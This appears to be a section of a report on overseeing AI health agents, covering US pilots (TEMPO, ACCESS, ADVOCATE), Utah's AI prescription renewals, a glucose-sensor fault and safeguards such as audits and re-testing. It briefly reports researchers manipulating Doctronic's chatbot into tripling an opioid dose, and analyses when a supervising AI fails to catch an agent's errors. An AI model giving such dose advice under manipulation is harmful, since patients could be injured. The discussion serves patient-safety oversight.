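### TEMPO and ACCESS

Two linked US programmes now bring some of these products to patients before the FDA has authorised them. ACCESS is a ten-year experiment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. It pays organisations to treat chronic conditions with the help of technology, based on patients' results (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*). TEMPO is an FDA pilot that lets manufacturers supply unauthorised devices to organisations in ACCESS.

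TEMPO covers high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression, anxiety and a few related conditions. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* says that to join, the manufacturer must be based in the US, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and the device must not have the potential for serious risk to patients. In return, the FDA may waive authorisation before sale and some rules for research, possibly including those on informed consent and ethics review. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that organisations using a TEMPO device must get enhanced consent from their patients.

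Manufacturers have to collect and report data on how their devices perform in ordinary use. The FDA also suggests that applicants propose a schedule, such as every six months, for reporting adverse events and new risks. The agency expects manufacturers to use the data to apply for normal authorisation later. The organisations in ACCESS are accountable for patients' results, such as blood pressure, blood sugar or scores for pain and mood. Medicare will publish these results after adjusting for how ill the patients were, according to McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* (2026).

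ACCESS began in July 2026, and on July 22 the FDA announced Dexcom as TEMPO's first participant. By August 21 TEMPO had four participants, out of a planned maximum of about 40, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Two of them use generative AI. Limbic's voice agent delivers talking therapy, and Cadence's software helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure drugs. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work for these uses. In 2027 ACCESS will add chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and help with quitting tobacco, according to *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026).

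The man with migraine would get nothing from either programme, because migraine isn't a qualifying condition. For patients who do qualify, paying companies for results gives those companies a reason to notice when a drug stops working, at least if the result is something they measure. For example, they would lose money if a patient's blood pressure crept back up.

But patients can improve after enrolment even if the care didn't help them. Suppose a man's blood pressure averages 140 and he enrols on a day when it reads 155. If the correlation between readings is 0.4, as it was for the pain scores earlier, his expected next reading is 146 even without treatment. Adjusting for illness would make comparisons between organisations fairer, but it wouldn't remove this effect, because patients at every organisation would regress to the mean. Medicare would need to compare enrolled patients with similar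 patients outside the programme to find out how much of the improvement came from the care.

### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from Doctronic, a telehealth company, renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI can renew drugs in that class without a doctor's approval, but it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

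Checking 250 renewals would expose common faults but could miss rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The test also covers only the time of renewal, when it may not be apparent that a drug is slowly failing.

Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but deciding whether someone should continue a drug taken for years is a different task. Security researchers at Mindgard later manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a recommended dose of an opioid. The pilot excludes opioids, but the attack showed that a determined user could get the public chatbot to give dangerous advice.

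A harder safety problem is that a renewal request assumes the drug still suits the patient, which makes it similar to the loaded questions in the STALE memory test. Models in that test often accepted such assumptions, even when they could detect a change if asked about it directly. A renewal system should therefore ask directly whether the drug still helps and compare the answer with the patient's condition before treatment. A rule that stopped the pilot only after serious injuries would also miss this failure, since a patient who keeps taking a useless migraine drug may never end up in hospital.

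### ADVOCATE and the supervising AI

In September 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme. The programme aims to build an AI agent for people with heart failure and a second AI to supervise it. The agent would talk to patients between appointments, read their records and wearable data, and change some prescriptions by itself.

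Three companies are building competing versions of the heart-failure agent. Updoc's design separates conversation from clinical decisions and checks every proposed action against rules written by clinicians. The insulin trial with smart speakers was similar, in that the software could change a dose only within limits set by the patient's clinician. Such rules should prevent an obviously dangerous dose, but they can't detect errors in the patient's record.

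In ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the supervisor would read what the patient and the agent say, then estimate how risky, urgent, accurate and uncertain each output is. It would let safe outputs go ahead and send the others to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor would halt the agent and switch it to a safe mode. It would also log the agent's activity. The stated goal is to end the current practice of having clinicians approve outputs before anyone acts on them.

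The teams test their prototypes on simulated patients after nine months. After a year, the agent should perform no worse than cardiologists at treatment, empathy and reasoning. Versions that survive two rounds of selection will go into randomised trials against usual care. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate them independently.

The supervisor makes the agent much safer only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose (with invented figures) the agent makes 200 wrong decisions in 10,000 and the supervisor catches 90% of them, so 20 get through. If half of the 200 come from false entries in patients' records, such as a drug the patient no longer takes, and the supervisor trusts the same records, it misses all 100 of those and 10 of the others, so 110 get through. A supervisor that could check pharmacy refills or ask the patient directly would be more useful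 than one that only rereads the agent's reasoning.

The randomised trials could reveal harm that neither AI detects, because they compare the results of patients who have an agent with the results of those who don't. But the trials would measure averages, so if the agent helped most patients and kept a few on a drug that had stopped working, the trial might still count as a success. Someone would have to look for those few patients separately.

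### The FreeStyle Libre 3 correction

In November 2025, Abbott warned American users that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. People with diabetes wear these sensors on the arm and read the results on a phone or receiver. Someone who trusts a false low might eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin, and over time their blood sugar could become dangerously high. The warning covered about three million sensors, and Abbott traced the fault to one production line.

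Abbott had received 736 reports worldwide of serious adverse events that might be linked to the fault, including 57 in the US. It also knew of seven deaths that might be linked, all outside the US. Some of these people may have become ill for other reasons, and Abbott may not have heard of every case.

This fault was easier to find than a bad inference because a finger-prick test can show that a sensor is wrong. The faulty sensors also came from the same line, so Abbott could trace them by serial number. And very high blood sugar can put someone in hospital, where a doctor has reason to ask about the sensor.

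Replacing the sensors also wouldn't correct an agent that had learned from their readings. After two weeks of falsely low glucose readings, the agent might have saved "tends to go low overnight" to the patient's profile and advised a snack before bed. That note would remain after the patient got a new sensor. A company that corrects a sensor should tell the developers of connected software which readings were unreliable, so that their agents can recheck any conclusions based on them.

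Most of an agent's slow errors would never be reported. Suppose an agent with 100,000 users wrongly tells one in ten to give up a harmless food. The 10,000 mistakes are spread across different patients and perhaps different foods, and hardly anyone is injured. Most of these patients will never find out that the food was safe for them, because they have stopped eating it. If the agent counts as a wellness product, its maker doesn't have to report even the injuries it hears about.

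Mandatory reporting remains worthwhile for sudden harms, such as a missed asthma attack or a dangerous dose, but a company would have to look for the slow errors itself. Its agent could, for instance, invite a random sample of users to reintroduce a food they had given up, provided they had no allergy or other medical reason to avoid it. If most of them felt no worse over several weeks, many of the saved triggers were probably false. The result would be weak evidence about any one user, but it could show that the agent was naming triggers too readily.

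### Dates and scheduled reviews

The easiest safeguard is to date each hypothesis and save the evidence behind it. In Murshed's StaleBench tests, both models became much more accurate when they could see the year next to each stored fact. Those were everyday facts that someone had stated outright, so the gain might be smaller for an inferred trigger. Xie and colleagues similarly recommend that the AI summaries patients bring to appointments show the platform, the sources and dates of the data, and the uncertainty. They have not tested this in clinics, and they propose measuring how much extra time staff need to check and document such summaries.

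A date helps only if someone acts on it, so every important belief also needs a scheduled review. The STALE results support asking directly, "Does the preventive still work?", instead of waiting for the patient to bring it up. If a drug is equally likely to stop working at any time, the average delay in finding out is six months with yearly reviews and about six weeks with reviews every three months, assuming the review recognises the change. Patients can do much of this without a doctor, which keeps the cost low.

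### Clinician sign-off

Changes to prescribed drugs need stronger protection. In *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD*, Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues (2026) studied eight people with heart disease, aged 64 to 82, through a seven-day diary and interviews. They say expert checks on such tools are essential. This is a reasonable design recommendation, but the study didn't test whether the checks prevent harm.

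A clinician's signature may not be enough, because a clinician who sees the agent's recommendation first may simply agree with it. Doctors in the hospital insulin trial accepted nearly all of the software's recommendations, and in the experiment with 46 physicians, many abandoned a correct answer after the model gave a wrong one.

The other objection to having clinicians review every recommendation is the time it takes. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients whose agents each produce one recommendation a week, and each recommendation takes three minutes to review. That is 50 hours of work a week, more than a full-time job. If clinicians reviewed only dose changes, and each patient had one every three months, they would have about 77 reviews a week, which would take about four hours. They would probably also be better at spotting bad recommendations, because they would be less tired.

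Clinicians could approve rules in advance for drugs whose effects can be measured reliably, as in the smart speaker trial, and review individual changes for all other drugs. In these reviews, the clinician should see the raw headache counts, refill dates and other medicines before the agent's conclusion. Clinics could also measure how often reviewers trust the agent too much by occasionally adding a recommendation they know to be wrong, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a patient. If reviewers approve most of these recommendations, their review does little to protect patients.

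### Audit logs and re-testing after updates

A log should record what the patient reported, which saved notes the agent used, what it advised and which version of the model was running. Without such a record, the doctors in the bromide case couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told their patient. The chats quoted in the Winters lawsuit, by contrast, let outsiders examine how the alleged advice changed over a year. Logs can't prevent the first injury, and they hold private information that a company could leak or misuse. Someone also has to review them. An auditor could pick a few saved triggers at random each month and trace each one back to the original evidence, which would have exposed the two evenings of red wine.

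Model updates create a separate risk because a new version can behave differently with the same patient record. In the psychiatric triage test, the newer model in one of four families identified fewer emergencies than the older one. An update may also affect how well an agent uses its memory, since Murshed found that sorting stored facts by date helped one model and hurt another. A developer that changes the model should therefore repeat its triage and memory tests on the whole agent, along with a test like the fading-treatment simulation.

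These tests have to be large. Suppose an update lowers the share of emergencies an agent recognises from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number it misses. A comparison with 100 different emergencies per version would usually fail to detect the drop, while one with 1,000 would nearly always detect it. Running 1,000 simulated cases costs much less than having doctors review them, so the developer could ask doctors to review only the cases where the two versions disagree.

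Regulators already let makers of AI devices agree on some future changes, and how to test them, before the product goes on sale. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) reports that ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, wants the FDA to use such plans for generative AI and to hold manufacturers accountable. The plans could spare companies a new application for every small update. Planning changes in advance would be harder for a company that builds its agent on another firm's model, because the supplier might change or withdraw the model on its own schedule. If its contract allows, the company could keep the old version running until the new one passes the agreed tests. Patients who use a general chatbot usually have no such protection, and may not know when the model reading their records has changed.
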